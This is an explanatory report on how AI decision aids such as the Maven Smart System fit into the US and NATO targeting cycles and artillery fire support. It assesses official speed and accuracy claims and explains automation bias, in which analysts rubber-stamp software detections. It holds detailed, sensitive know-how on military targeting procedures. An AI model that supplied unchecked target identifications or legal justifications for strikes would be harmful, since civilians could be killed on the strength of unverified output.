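# Artificial intelligence in military targeting and fire support: how decision aids fit the targeting cycle, where over-trust enters, and who is accountable

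## How does a military choose, check and strike targets?

Artificial intelligence in military targeting means software that helps people find possible targets, gather evidence on them, match them to weapons and prepare the orders to strike. People still decide whether to strike. The US military's main software of this kind is the Maven Smart System. Armed forces added these tools to a long-established procedure in which a proposed target passes through analysts, lawyers, staff officers and commanders, several of whom can block it.

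In the United States the governing text is Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting* ("joint" means involving more than one service). The current edition replaced the one of September 2018 and can be opened online only with a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025. The 2018 edition is public because of a freedom-of-information release (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). Two public documents show current practice. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) sets out a six-phase cycle modelled on the joint one, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) gives the phase names that US officers now learn. Job titles vary somewhat between the services.

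US doctrine defines a target as an entity that performs a function for the enemy and that the force is considering for engagement. It can be a facility, an individual, a virtual entity, a piece of equipment or an organisation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) states that calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

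### The six phases

The joint targeting cycle is the process a military uses to select targets that serve a commander's objectives, check them, strike them and assess the results. The phases overlap, and at any time a headquarters has different targets at different points in the cycle.

| Phase | Main product | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent | Targeting guidance, including a list of the most valuable kinds of target | The commander |
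| 2. Target development and prioritization | Validated targets on an official target list | The target validation authority |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | A draft prioritized list with weapon options and damage estimates | Specialist analysts; the target engagement authority settles open disputes |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The approved joint integrated prioritized target list | The joint force commander; the target engagement authority for each strike package |
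| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Orders to units, including the air tasking order, and the strike itself | The commander directing the forces, who for aircraft is the joint force air component commander |
| 6. Combat assessment | Damage assessments and a recommendation on striking again | The commander, who decides on any new strike |

The validation authority, which decides whether something may go on a target list, is easy to confuse with the engagement authority, which decides whether the force will strike that target with a particular weapon in the coming period. A commander may hold both powers or delegate them.

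### A depot, from nomination to damage assessment

Suppose a US-led force wants to cross a river within range of an enemy corps's artillery. The corps keeps its shells in five sheds beside a railway siding on the edge of a small town.

In phase 1 the commander sets the objective of protecting the crossing. The intelligence section lists what the enemy needs to keep firing (high-value targets), and a working group picks out those whose loss would most help the friendly plan (high-payoff targets), including ammunition. The staff also writes target selection standards, which specify how recent and accurate a report must be before anyone acts on it. In a sample U.S. Marine Corps table, a report on an ammunition holding point stays usable for six hours and must be accurate to 200 metres. For a heavy rocket launcher, which can drive away, the limits are 30 minutes and 100 metres. The commander's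 approval of the list is the first human check, but it covers a category of target, and nobody has yet examined these five sheds closely.

Target development turns a suspected site into a documented target. Analysts at the combatant command, the permanent headquarters responsible for the region, study the enemy's ammunition supply as a system and identify the parts it cannot do without. An analyst then nominates the depot and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds its intelligence, planning and legal material. In NATO's list, the basic stage of development covers identification, location, function, significance and description. The intermediate stage adds enough intelligence to establish what the site does. Once the folder passes the command's quality control, a second human check, the depot joins the candidate target list.

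The evidence may then go to the wider intelligence community for a second opinion, a step called vetting. The validation authority can insist on vetting, but according to the U.S. Marine Corps, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs' instruction on target development does not require it.

Validation is compulsory. It is the check that the depot serves the commander's objectives and that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow a strike on it. At the targeting coordination board, a regular meeting of the decision-maker and the staff, the validation authority sees a summary that officers call a "baseball card" and chooses among three outcomes:

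- The depot goes on the joint target list, which holds targets free of restrictions, or on the restricted target list, whose entries carry conditions.
- The depot goes back to the analysts for more work.
- The depot goes forward for the no-strike list, the register of places and people that law or policy protects from attack. Taking an entry off that list again needs the combatant commander's approval.

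Our depot stands beside a busy road, so it goes on the restricted list with a ban on cluster shells, whose unexploded bomblets would endanger traffic. One national database holds the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the folders. The Pentagon is replacing this database over several years. A designated organisation, usually the combatant command, must keep each entry current.

Phase 3 covers how to hit the depot and what else the strike would damage. Analysts use weaponeering software to predict how much damage a given munition would do at a given aimpoint. A certified specialist measures the aimpoint's coordinates in three dimensions. Another analyst does the collateral damage estimation, which predicts harm to civilians and civilian objects. In outline, this analyst works out how far the weapon's effects reach, which civilian buildings lie within that distance, and whether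 another weapon, fuze or angle of attack would spare them. If none would, the analyst estimates how many people are likely to be there.

The method covers only the bomb's own effects, so for an ammunition depot it leaves out shells that cook off in the sheds and land in the town. The U.S. Marine Corps assigns such consequences to a separate collateral effects analysis, in which an analyst traces second-, third- and fourth-order effects. Specialists in civilian harm at the combatant command may add their own study, but a Marine task force must do one only when ordered. The command's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on legal limits. If the staff expects heavy collateral damage or serious political consequences, the depot may become a sensitive target, and approval then moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

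The board meets again in phase 4. In the sample agenda, the staff reviews the rules of engagement, reports on the previous day's strikes and the current intelligence, and then asks for decisions. The engagement authority approves or refuses the package for the depot, which specifies the target, aimpoints and weapon. The joint force commander approves the whole prioritized list. Planners draw a cut line across the list where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The targets above the line, including the depot, will most likely be struck in that period.

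The air tasking order then assigns the mission. It covers a fixed period of operations, usually 24 hours, and the joint air operations centre usually takes 72 to 96 hours to plan it. The staff divides the air effort according to the commander's guidance, matches targets to effects and weapons, writes a master air attack plan, and issues the order with its special instructions. Bombs may therefore reach the depot three or four days after planners began that day's order, and the intelligence in the folder may be even older.

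Doctrine therefore calls for two identifications. Positive identification, during phases 2 and 3, establishes from observation what the site is. Combat identification, in phase 5, establishes that what the force now sees is characterised well enough to support the decision to engage. For the depot, that means checking whether lorries are still loading shells and whether anybody else has moved into the sheds. Staff on the operations floor follow such changes and can adjust the plan. The aircrew are the last people who can check, though a crew dropping satellite-guided bombs on fixed coordinates may see little of what they hit.

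After the strike, intelligence analysts assess the damage in three steps. They judge the physical damage to the sheds, then whether the depot can still do its job and how long repairs would take, and finally how the damage affects the enemy's whole ammunition supply. Operations and fires staff separately judge whether the munition performed as predicted ("fires" is the military's word for using artillery, missiles, air strikes and the like to produce an effect). Intelligence staff also look for civilian harm, through imagery and other means. Marine doctrine calls for more than one intelligence source to support each damage conclusion. In practice, according to the same doctrine, a drone photographing yesterday's target is often unavailable to look for tomorrow's. If the depot still works, the staff recommends whether to strike again and the commander decides, which brings the target back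 to the board.

### When the target will not wait

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting, which handles targets planned in advance, typically by days or weeks. Dynamic targeting works within hours and handles targets that the staff identified too late, or did not select in time, for the planned cycle. Some of these are already on a list but become reachable sooner than expected, while others are complete surprises. An on-call target, such as a missile launcher that the staff has planned against but not yet located, goes through deliberate planning and then dynamic execution. Once a Marine headquarters has submitted its share of the air tasking order, it has little scope to change it, so anything new goes through the dynamic process.

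The services' shared manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, but the U.S. Marine Corps publishes the six steps of dynamic targeting, known as F2T2EA. These steps would apply if a launcher rolled out of one of the sheds on the morning of the crossing.

1. Find: a sensor detects the vehicle and analysts characterise it as a possible target.
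2. Fix: they establish its location and identity. Positive identification happens here.
3. Track: they keep it under observation as it moves.
4. Target: the engagement authority, or someone with delegated power, decides to strike, and the staff selects and coordinates the means.
5. Engage: a unit attacks, after combat identification.
6. Assess: observers make a first judgement of the result.

All of this takes place inside phase 5 of the larger cycle. Doctrine requires the same general standards of diligence and legal analysis as for planned targets, but allows for the force knowing less about a dynamic target before it strikes. The decision also tends to be made lower in the chain of command. The commander approves an attack guidance matrix in advance, a table of which kinds of target to attack, when, by what means and with what effect. A watch officer can then act on it as targets appear.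 The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledges that decentralising dynamic targeting in this way often carries relatively high risk.

### The Army's method and the path to a gun

Ground forces use a shorter sequence called D3A (decide, detect, deliver, assess). The current manual is the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), which replaced a 2015 version and covers headquarters from brigade to theatre level. Marine ground units use the same method.

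"Decide" covers most of the planning. The staff ranks the high-payoff targets, sets the selection standards, fills in the attack guidance matrix and specifies which strikes will need a damage assessment. "Detect" is the search, using drones, radars, patrols and intercepted signals. The intelligence section compares each detection with the selection standards and passes likely targets to the fire support staff. "Deliver" is the attack. The staff confirms that the planned weapon is still available and can do the job. "Assess" leads to another strike, a new choice of targets or a change in the commander's guidance. In the U.S. Marine Corps version, the fire support centre may judge a target important enough to engage without additional confirmation.

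The Army and the Marine Corps have processed artillery missions through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) since the 1990s. A forward observer who sees a rocket launcher halt in a tree line, for example, sends a call for fire by voice or digital device, giving the target's location, its description and the kind of attack wanted. AFATDS compares the request with guidance that the staff has loaded beforehand: target priorities, selection standards, attack guidance, and the lines and zones on the map that restrict firing. It shows any conflicts and proposes a firing unit and a munition, which an operator accepts or changes.

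Before anyone fires, staff clear the mission by confirming that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way and that no restriction forbids it. The fire direction officer then gives the fire order. A howitzer's crew receives a direction and an elevation for the barrel, while a rocket launcher's crew receives the target's coordinates. The crew fires on command, and the observer watches the impact, corrects the aim if necessary and reports the result. The human checks here are the observer's identification, the operator's acceptance, the clearance and the fire order. With rehearsed crews, these checks can take minutes in total, whereas the depot spent days in the system.

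### Where NATO differs

NATO's six-phase targeting cycle resembles the American one and differs mostly in who takes part in decisions. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves target sets, the broad categories from which commanders may choose. A Target Validation Board, which the joint task force commander chairs or delegates, then validates individual targets with help from operations, intelligence and legal staff. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations. NATO's sequence for dynamic targeting adds an "exploit" step before the assessment, and its assessments include a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

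The United States recorded ten reservations to the NATO document. In one, it rejects the requirement that a gender adviser, who analyses how a strike would affect women, men, girls and boys differently, review targets before validation. Other reservations are legal. The document presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States objected in 2021 that customary law contains no such presumption, and that one might require more certainty than is possible in combat. In July 2023 the Pentagon moved closer to its allies' position by revising its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

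The NATO text and the US view also differ on buildings with both military and civilian uses. Under the NATO text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The US view is that an object loses its protection when it is used for military purposes, since otherwise an enemy could shield a command post by keeping a ward open around it. In a coalition, the same target folder could therefore pass validation in one headquarters and fail in another.

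### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather and analyse data and recommend actions that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The distinction depends on whether a person takes the last decision before force is used, however sophisticated the software is. A program that searched satellite images, found the five sheds, filled in the target folder and proposed a bomb would be decision support if an engagement authority still had to approve the strike. A fairly simple drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its library is an autonomous weapon, because its crew chooses the area and the type of radar but not the specific radar it hits.

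A system is hard to classify when an officer approves one recommended strike after another, each within seconds. It counts as decision support because nothing fires until the officer agrees. But if the officer would have approved anything the software proposed, the system may be close to autonomous in effect, because automatic approval would have led to the same strikes.

Speed alone does not show which description fits. A watch officer who takes five seconds to approve fire on a launcher may be relying on hours of other people's work, because analysts have identified the vehicle, the commander has approved the matrix and staff have cleared the ground. The same approval has less human judgment behind it when the software also supplied the identification and the damage estimate, and no person examined either. It also matters whether the officer can see evidence apart from the recommendation,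 has time to weigh it and can refuse without penalty. Even under those conditions, an officer may fail to reject a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. A commander ought to worry about an officer who has approved several hundred recommendations and rejected none, although a careful officer using a very accurate system would leave nearly the same record.

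## What do AI tools do at each step, and how much faster is the work?

The value of an officer's approval depends partly on what the software has already done. The public record on the Maven Smart System (MSS) is unusually full for a military targeting tool, though much of it comes from the Pentagon and Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds the software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds details from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

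### From drone video to targeting software

Project Maven started in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved a plan to run AI over drone footage. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later got some value from the software, and during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

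Google worked on the project early on but declined to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had wanted Google to build a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a dot to get a target's coordinates. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Cukor took the idea to Palantir instead, and it became MSS.

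The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, turned the map into a targeting tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers found practice targets with the software, passed them up the chain of command for approval and fired on them, first in simulation and later with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 90-day development cycle timed to the exercises, with at least 21 companies taking part. OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024), quoting a Bloomberg feature, reports that the corps's first experiment, in 2020, was the first time American soldiers struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, in this case a tank. The test as a whole did not go especially well,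 according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a later CSET study.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the algorithms in a real war. They were not adapted to snow or to Russian tanks, so engineers retrained them, sometimes overnight, on images of the armoured column heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly passing Ukraine "points of interest", packages of location data that the Americans deliberately did not call targets. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a record of 267. In early 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged using Maven's algorithms to locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and to narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria.

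*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that NATO began using its own version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) in the spring of 2025, and that by October 2025 ten member states were seeking to buy it for their national forces. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget, before the fiscal year ended in September. The memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance (Bloomberg, 2026). A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps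 makes Maven available service-wide*).

Ukraine's own system, Delta, resembles MSS in its basic design. It is a digital map on which Ukrainian units share what drones, satellites, sensors and people report about the enemy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with MSS, and with Israel's Gospel and Lavender, as software that draws intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets, although they see substantial differences among these systems. Volunteers started Delta as a shared map, the defence ministry took it over, and its developers later added automatic detection. Project Maven developed in the opposite order, starting with image recognition and adding the map and the targeting workflow later. Delta also runs on ordinary laptops and tablets near the front, whereas Marines could reach MSS only through a classified network until October 2026.

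### From sensor to gun

MSS automates some steps of targeting, makes recommendations at others and leaves several largely as they were.

| Step | Status | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Automated | Software merges the feeds on one map |
| Detection | Automated | Software marks and labels objects in images |
| Confirming labels | Manual | Analysts accept or reject each detection |
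| Checking against the commander's criteria | Mostly manual | Staff compare detections with approved lists and standards |
| Pairing target and weapon | Recommended | Software ranks the options and a person chooses |
| Sending orders to artillery | Automated after approval | Software passes the target and fire order to AFATDS |
| Choosing munition and aimpoint for air strikes | Mostly manual | Planners use separate tools and their own judgment |
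| Building the air tasking order | Mostly manual | Staff work largely in spreadsheets and slides |
| Damage assessment | Supported | Software shows and stores the evidence and analysts judge it |

The first step is more about connecting data sources than about AI. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 of them, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and reports on friendly units. Many came in formats that other systems could not read, and analysts sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, putting everything on one screen would have saved a lot of time even without image recognition.

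Computer-vision models, which are programs trained on labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, then search the images. MSS puts a yellow box around possible targets on the user's screen. Many of the models come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government and runs its own branch of Maven. When officials mention "Maven", they may mean the NGA's image analysis, Palantir's platform or both.

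One NGA tool scans satellite images hundreds of kilometres across. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, explains its use in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The tool works on both ordinary photographs and radar images, and the objects it detects include missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. After a satellite passes over and an algorithm processes the image, the whole staff, including the artillery's intelligence officer and the imagery analysts, sees the same detections at the same time.

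An analyst accepts or rejects each detection, and developers use these decisions to improve the model. The staff then compare the accepted detections with the high-payoff target list, the target selection standards and the attack guidance matrix. Chabrier-Montijo calls this vetting and validation, but it is a much lighter review than the ammunition depot received, because no board examines the individual target. An analyst who accepts a label confirms that the object is, for example, a rocket launcher, but not whose it is, whether it still works or who is standing next to it.

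The remaining detections go to Target Workbench, a part of MSS, where they are ranked by priority and sent to a unit that can strike. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina. The corps also showed that it could complete its special review of a sensitive target within two hours.

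To pair a target with a weapon, the user selects the target on the map and sees which aircraft or firing units can reach it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the display compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes a ranking, and the user picks an option and sends the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

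Once a person has approved an artillery strike, MSS sends the target data and the fire order to AFATDS, the artillery's existing command system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this as an advantage because retyping is slow and leads to mistakes. However, whoever retyped the coordinates had to read them a second time. The fire direction centre and the gun crew still have to make their own checks.

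Air strikes gain less from these tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the staff who assemble the prioritized target list have done most of the work in Excel and PowerPoint. Different headquarters end up with different versions, and the resulting errors can put civilians or friendly troops at risk. The US Air Force has digital tools for parts of the job, some of which use AI, but the two researchers identified none that manages the whole air tasking cycle. They also expect planners to keep matching weapons to targets by their own judgment, using software to collect the information they need. As the study acknowledges, classification limits what outsiders can know about such tools, so the Pentagon may have more automation than the study found.

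It is also unclear how much the software helps to predict civilian harm. According to CSIS, MSS shows where civilian populations are on the same display as the targets. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities, which is not exhaustive, has no entry for collateral damage estimation or legal review, although the entry for "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" is broad enough that it could include either.

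After the strike, users can watch the target through the same video and satellite feeds and store their assessments in the system. Analysts judge whether a bridge is down or a depot is still working. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think language models could speed up this stage in the future.

### What language models add

MSS added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, after image recognition. It accesses them through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and MSS used it into 2026, when a dispute over permitted uses led the government to order its removal. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of these models MSS would use.

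The most obvious addition is that users can ask questions in ordinary language. Someone planning the river crossing might ask which rail sidings within 60 kilometres have had new lorry traffic since Monday, and get an answer without knowing which database holds the reports. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

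A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed some of this in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), saying that MSS can sift large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Palantir's documents describe three further tools. Maven Threads works on documents a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants loaded with an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions on top of a language model. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with which ally.

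These descriptions show what the software can do, but give much less evidence of how staff used it in a war. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran. A widely known 2023 Palantir video, in which an analyst chats with an assistant and receives three plans of attack, used a fictional scenario to show features the company was still planning.

Some press coverage of the Iran war also credited the language models with ranking targets and drafting the legal justification for strikes. Neither the Pentagon spokesperson's description nor the CSIS account includes either function. The word "rank" may have caused part of the confusion, because the documented recommendation algorithm ranks weapons for a target that somebody has already selected. AFATDS was also applying the commander's target priorities long before language models existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the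 War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but that statement covers the whole platform. Manson reports that the language models did not find targets in imagery but sped up the work around that step. Current models are well able to draft legal justifications, so somebody may have tried it on a classified network, but there is little public evidence that anyone did.

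Language models also produce output that is harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but checking a one-page summary of 200 intelligence reports requires reading the reports, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

### Testing the speed claims

Officials and journalists cite a few figures to support the claim that AI has made targeting much faster. These figures come from quite different kinds of evidence.

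| Figure | Kind of evidence | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 staff against more than 2,000 in 2003 | Demonstration in exercises | People in or supporting one targeting cell |
| 80 targets an hour against 30 | One officer's estimate | Targets that the officer could sign off |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Goal | Targets chosen and targets dismissed |
| 5,000 targets a day against 1,000 | An official's estimate | Targets the force could "hit" or the system could "process", depending on the account |
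| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Observed result | Targets struck in Iran, however the force found them |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which could draw on more than 2,000 staff. The study team interviewed participants and watched one of the development exercises, so its account is better evidence than a press release. But the corps was shooting at practice targets on its own ranges, with no enemy returning fire. The count of 20 also leaves out the satellite operators, NGA modellers and contractors whose work the cell used, and the public version of the study does not define "performance".

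The claim has grown as people have repeated it. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), the director of the NGA said the corps matched and even exceeded the 2003 cell. By 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were describing a cut from 2,000 people to 20 for "the targeting cycle", which covers much more than one cell's work on urgent targets. They also date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

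Bloomberg published a more modest and perhaps more believable estimate in 2024, from an Army targeting officer who could sign off about 30 targets an hour without Maven and as many as 80 with it. At the higher rate, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes. These figures count approvals and don't measure how many were correct. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes the same officer as a sceptic who was won over and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the software had flagged each object.

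Making a thousand decisions an hour has always been an aspiration. Probasco records it as Army leaders' vision for "high-quality decisions", and the NGA's director used nearly the same words a year later. The count includes decisions to dismiss a target, so a unit could reach a thousand while striking very little. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing them evenly would each have 72 seconds per decision, about what the Bloomberg officer's estimates imply. The corps has run exercises named after the goal. As Chabrier-Montijo describes it, the one in June 2023 was more like a stress test than proof that anyone had reached the goal. Organisers fed analysts thousands of detections from several parts of the world, and the Army Research Lab and the NGA collected the results to improve later models.

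The largest figure has the weakest source, an unnamed NGA official. The official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media gives the same figures as targets the system could process, and CSIS describes them as a tenfold and then a fivefold increase in "targeting speed". The estimate is plausible as the number of candidate targets the software can process in a day, but hitting 5,000 targets also takes thousands of munitions and the aircraft or launchers to deliver them, which a language model does not supply.

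Actual strikes were far below it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Officials told Terrill that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours. Compared with the first-day count, this suggests that the rate fell once the force had struck the targets it had spent longest preparing.

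The first-day total is an observed result, but it does not show how much AI contributed. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS but gives no count from an earlier campaign, and the baseline appears to be the NGA official's estimate again. Manson, who has reported that MSS and Claude were both in use, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a thousand targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". With weeks of planning and enough aircraft and missiles, a country can strike a great many fixed sites on the first morning using older software. A fair test would compare campaigns of similar size and preparation with and without MSS, but no such pair exists.

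Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this means that the labor per target fell more than a thousandfold. This is a vendor's claim, and one person can hardly have repeated the legal review, damage estimates and intelligence checks that doctrine requires for 2,000 targets in that time. Sankar may have meant a narrower task, such as matching targets to weapons.

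The evidence is better for particular steps. Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now get it within minutes, with the detections already marked. The NGA's director said in 2025 that the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes in one unit's targeting cell during a recent exercise. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours and sometimes days into seconds. All three are officials with a programme to defend, but their statements fit the way the software works, since computers are quick at finding objects in large images, moving data between systems and filling in messages.

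Cutting a step to seconds shortens the whole sequence only if the next step can keep up. Artillery may fire on a launcher within its range minutes after the launcher is detected. If aircraft are to bomb a factory, saving three hours on the imagery makes little difference while the air tasking order takes three days, although officers can send a few urgent targets to aircraft held on alert. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery firing at the new pace will soon run out of shells unless resupply speeds up too. The Iran war exposed a similar limit and showed the Pentagon that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks.

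Usage figures also don't measure how much of the output was good. The Pentagon's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the war (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and MSS processes roughly 6 million pages of text a day. Both figures show only that people used the software heavily.

### How accurate are the detections?

Much less public information is available about accuracy than about speed. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in an older test, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and the system did worse in other terrain. Developers have retrained the models many times since, and computer vision has improved a great deal, so the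 60 percent figure is not a reliable measure of Maven's accuracy today.

The test was also a poor guide to what an analyst would see on the screen, because a detector can miss a real launcher or mistake a milk tanker for one. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, and a model finds 90 percent of the launchers while mislabelling only 1 percent of the other vehicles. It will mark 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so more than two thirds of its detections will be false. A developer could honestly advertise the 90 percent figure, but an analyst would need to know the share of false detections, which changes with the number of real targets in the area and therefore from week to week during a war.

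Accuracy also depends on conditions. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. A single accuracy figure for all of Maven would therefore mean little. Useful figures would be broken down by type of object, sensor, terrain and season.

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on assurances about how AI tools perform in the wars of 2026. Stanley told an audience in May that the Pentagon was diligently testing its algorithms, and argued that people and machines checking each other would make fewer errors than either alone. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That finding is compatible with better detection, because recognising an object correctly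 is only part of choosing a target correctly. A vision model can reliably identify a building, but knowing whether it is a barracks or, as at Minab, a school depends on records that people have to keep up to date.

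## What is automation bias, and what causes it?

Automation bias is usually defined as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition comes from a 1998 study of airline pilots by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes and refines it. An analyst's approval of a wrongly labelled target counts as automation bias only if other evidence could have exposed the mistake.

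These errors come in two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, an analyst might accept software's label of a milk tanker as a rocket launcher without opening the video feed, which plainly shows a tanker. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, the software might miss a real launcher, and the analyst might then overlook it even though it is visible in the video feed.

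Jovchevski and colleagues attribute an error to automation bias only if someone with the right expertise could have recognised the available information as contradictory without unreasonable effort. They exclude errors that result from an impossible workload. By this definition, an analyst who has 45 seconds per target, with the decisive photograph in another database, is not biased, and the fault lies with whoever set the pace. They call automation bias weak when the person never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong when the person looks at it and follows the machine anyway.

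### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Several other things can lead an analyst to approve the milk tanker. Changing one detail of the case usually separates them.

If the analyst had only the label and no video feed, and the software had a much better record than analysts at identifying such vehicles, accepting the label would be justified reliance. The mistake about the tanker would then be one of the errors that even a sensible policy will produce.

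Complacency is a failure to monitor the automation, whether or not it has recommended anything. If the feed froze ten minutes ago and nobody noticed, the staff have been complacent even if they approved no target. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. Complacency and automation bias can overlap. If an analyst misses a launcher because no yellow box appeared, the error fits both descriptions.

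Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates, whoever supplies the number. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a detection tool that reports "AI content: 87%", which may fix a teacher's view of an essay before they have read it closely. In the tanker case, researchers could test for anchoring by giving a second analyst the same confidence figure and attributing it to a colleague. If both analysts move equally far towards the figure, anchoring is enough to explain the result. Any extra movement by the analyst who got the figure from the software is automation bias.

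Automation bias differs from confirmation bias, which is a preference for evidence that supports what one already believes. If an analyst expects a launcher and the software correctly reports a milk tanker, automation bias would lead the analyst to accept the report and let the vehicle go, whereas confirmation bias would lead the analyst to keep treating it as a launcher.

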